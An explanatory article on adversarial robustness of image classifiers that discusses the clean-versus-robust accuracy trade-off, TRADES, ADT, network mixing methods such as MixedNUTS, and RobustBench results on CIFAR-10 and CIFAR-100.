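If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and resists any perturbation smaller than r. This classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An attacked image is less than r from its clean original, so it is more than r from every member of any other class. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27 levels, while the attacker is limited to 8.

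The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every possible member of each class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. Such classifiers correctly label only around 35% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, according to *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023).

Yang and colleagues object that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model are not separated, because Gaussian noise can take any value. This is true, but distances between samples would not show it. In 50,000 samples from the example above, the closest two from opposite classes would be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times ε. Samples in thousands of dimensions are nearly always far apart, so the distances in the table cannot rule out an unavoidable trade-off. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets,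 not the underlying distributions.

### Most of the loss appears on new images

The better evidence for their view is the difference between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their PGD-trained network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images but only 83.51% of clean test images, compared with 100% and 93.81% for an ordinary network. The PGD-trained network therefore lost about ten points on test images and almost nothing on training images. This does not settle the question, because a large network can memorise its training images even when a trade-off is unavoidable. A stronger test is whether better training reduces the loss.

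Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. With TRADES on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. The robust generalisation gap shrank from 33.3 points to 7.9. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, at 0.9 points in clean accuracy and 2.4 points in accuracy under PGD. With plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4.

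Adding training data helps much more. Generated images raised the clean accuracy of a WRN-70-16 by about six points and also raised its robust accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise says the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

Limited data and imperfect training methods therefore explain much of the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Some trade-off probably remains at ε = 8/255, because Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label.

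### How TRADES sets the balance

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) splits robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but an attacker can make it misclassify. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks had 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under a 20-step PGD attack, so its natural error was 15.1% and its boundary error was 28.3%.

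Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each part:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{x_i'\in B(x_i,\varepsilon)}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's class probabilities for the clean image and for the attacked one. Its target is the network's prediction for the clean image, not the label. The weight β (1/λ in the paper) sets how heavily the loss penalises a change in the prediction.

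Consider two invented networks in a two-class problem:

| Network | True class, clean image | True class, attacked image | Loss, β = 1 | Loss, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident but unstable | 90% | 50% | 0.47 | 2.31 |
| Less confident but stable | 60% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.51 |

With β = 1, training favours the unstable network. With β = 6, it strongly favours the stable one.

The same shift appears in real networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β, including these:

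| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points, but raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1.0 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, an easier task, clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 points over the whole range of β.

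Since changing β moves a model along this curve, a method is better only if it improves one accuracy without lowering the other. Averaging the two can mislead. *Robust Alignment* ranks methods on CIFAR-100 by the mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. SOVR has 52.10% and 24.30%, for a mean of 38.2%. An ordinary PreActResNet-18, a network of about the same size, has 72.92% clean accuracy, so its mean would be about 36.5% even if its AutoAttack accuracy were zero. Bunzel deliberately keeps the two accuracies separate.

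### ADT with the TRADES loss

ADT also works with the TRADES loss. Dong and colleagues combined the two on a WRN-34-10, with ε = 0.031 (just under 8/255). The last column again gives the worst case over all their attacks.

| β | Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRADES | 87.99% | 51.08% | 47.75% |
| 1 | ADT, main version | 89.74% | 52.39% | 49.05% |
| 1 | ADT, generator for μ and σ | 88.86% | 54.44% | 50.78% |
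| 1 | ADT, generator from noise | 88.80% | 54.22% | 50.14% |
| 6 | TRADES | 84.02% | 56.06% | 52.64% |
| 6 | ADT, main version | 84.66% | 57.71% | 54.21% |
| 6 | ADT, generator for μ and σ | 84.85% | 57.67% | 54.09% |
| 6 | ADT, generator from noise | 84.96% | 57.82% | 53.66% |

Raising β from 1 to 6 raises TRADES's worst-case accuracy by 4.9 points and lowers its clean accuracy by 4.0. All three versions of ADT beat TRADES on both measures at both settings. The main version gains 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 of worst-case accuracy at β = 1, and 0.6 and 1.6 points at β = 6. As far as these attacks can show, ADT improves the trade-off itself, which is some of the best evidence for training on a region. The improvement is small, though, and Dong and colleagues' own TRADES network was slightly weaker than the original, which has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% under AutoAttack.

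### Why nearer points and softer labels might raise clean accuracy

RAT and AVmixup train on many points closer to the clean image than the one PGD produces. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, this rewards the classifier for continuing to use the weak features. A perturbation at a quarter of the full attack's strength only moves their mean from 0.03 to 0.015, and the sign of their average is still right 93% of the time. At half strength the average carries no information, and at full strength its sign is nearly always wrong. Both methods draw about a quarter of their samples from below half strength.

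Softer labels also help preserve accuracy on clean images. A one-hot label on a strongly perturbed image trains the network to be certain of its prediction, which it can do only by no longer using features that the attack reverses. A label that gives the correct class a probability of 55% puts less pressure on the network to drop those features. This fits Song and colleagues' ablation, where nearly all of RAT's gain in clean accuracy came from the soft labels.

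The weak features that improve clean accuracy are also those an attacker can exploit. If a method raises clean accuracy by keeping them, robust accuracy should fall, though a weak attack may not reveal the fall. A large rise in both accuracies is therefore a reason to run stronger attacks.

### When both accuracies rise

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, as of April 2026, eight defended networks trained without extra or generated images have clean accuracy above 89%, but none of them has more than 37% accuracy under AutoAttack. They include feature scattering, with 89.98% clean and 36.64% robust accuracy, and ClusTR, with 91.03% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy. Among networks trained without extra images that stay above 50% under AutoAttack, the highest clean accuracy is 88.71%.

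RAT has about 93% clean accuracy with no extra images, which would put it far outside this pattern if its reported robustness held. EvoUAD-AT, at about 87%, is well within the pattern.

Smaller gains in both clean and robust accuracy can remain when robustness is measured with AutoAttack. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) changed the training loss and compared the result with a well-tuned version of TRADES. For a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 84.33% to 84.50% and AutoAttack accuracy from 55.19% to 55.79%. For a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 1.1.

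AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. A network with a component based on differential equations scored 71.28%, but its accuracy fell to 64.20% when the test included perturbations generated using the network it was built from. MeanSparse, which removes small variations from a network's internal features, scored 75.28%, but attacks designed to get around that step lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Bunzel still reports 75.28% and calls the MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10.

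### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Another approach leaves the trade-off within each network alone and combines two networks. Bai, Anderson and colleagues average the class probabilities of an ordinary network g and a robust network h:

$$\text{mix}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g(x)+\alpha\,h(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1$$

This works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose α = 0.8 and the image shows a dog:

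| Situation | Ordinary network | Robust network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | Dog 100% | Cat 40%, dog 35% | Dog 48%, cat 32% |
| Attacked image | Cat 100% | Dog 55%, cat 25% | Dog 44%, cat 40% |

The ordinary network corrects the robust network's unconfident mistake on the clean image. On the attacked image, the robust network's lead is large enough to override the ordinary network's error. The mixture is guaranteed to keep the right answer if the robust network's lead over the second class is at least (1 − α)/α everywhere in the ε-ball, which is 25 percentage points in this example.

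Their full method, adaptive smoothing, adds a third network that detects signs of an attack and changes α for each image. An attacker can target the detector too, so they trained it on attacks aimed at the whole system. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses no detector and requires no additional training. It transforms the robust network's logits to widen the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, with three parameters set by a simple search. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust network, and its robust accuracy was only 0.87 points lower.

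Mixing requires running at least two networks. The ordinary one can be pre-trained on large outside datasets, so some of the gain in clean accuracy comes from more data. The robustness figures look fairly reliable, because an attack adapted to MixedNUTS lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 70.08% to 69.71%.

### The best results in 2025 and 2026

The table combines RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists, both as of April 2026, and adds Wu, Song and colleagues' 2025 transformer, which is not on the CIFAR-10 list. Robust accuracy is the lowest known figure for each network at ε = 8/255.

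| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2, generated images | 95.76% | 74.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16, generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16, generated images | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |

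The ranking has changed little recently. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the same two Wide ResNets first on their datasets, and Bunzel notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. On ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, MixedNUTS has 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the transformer beats both mixed classifiers on both measures. Its clean accuracy is also a point higher than that of the ordinary WRN-28-10 on RobustBench (94.78%), although the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. On CIFAR-100, the most robust single network is still 5.5 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary WRN-28-10, which is much smaller.
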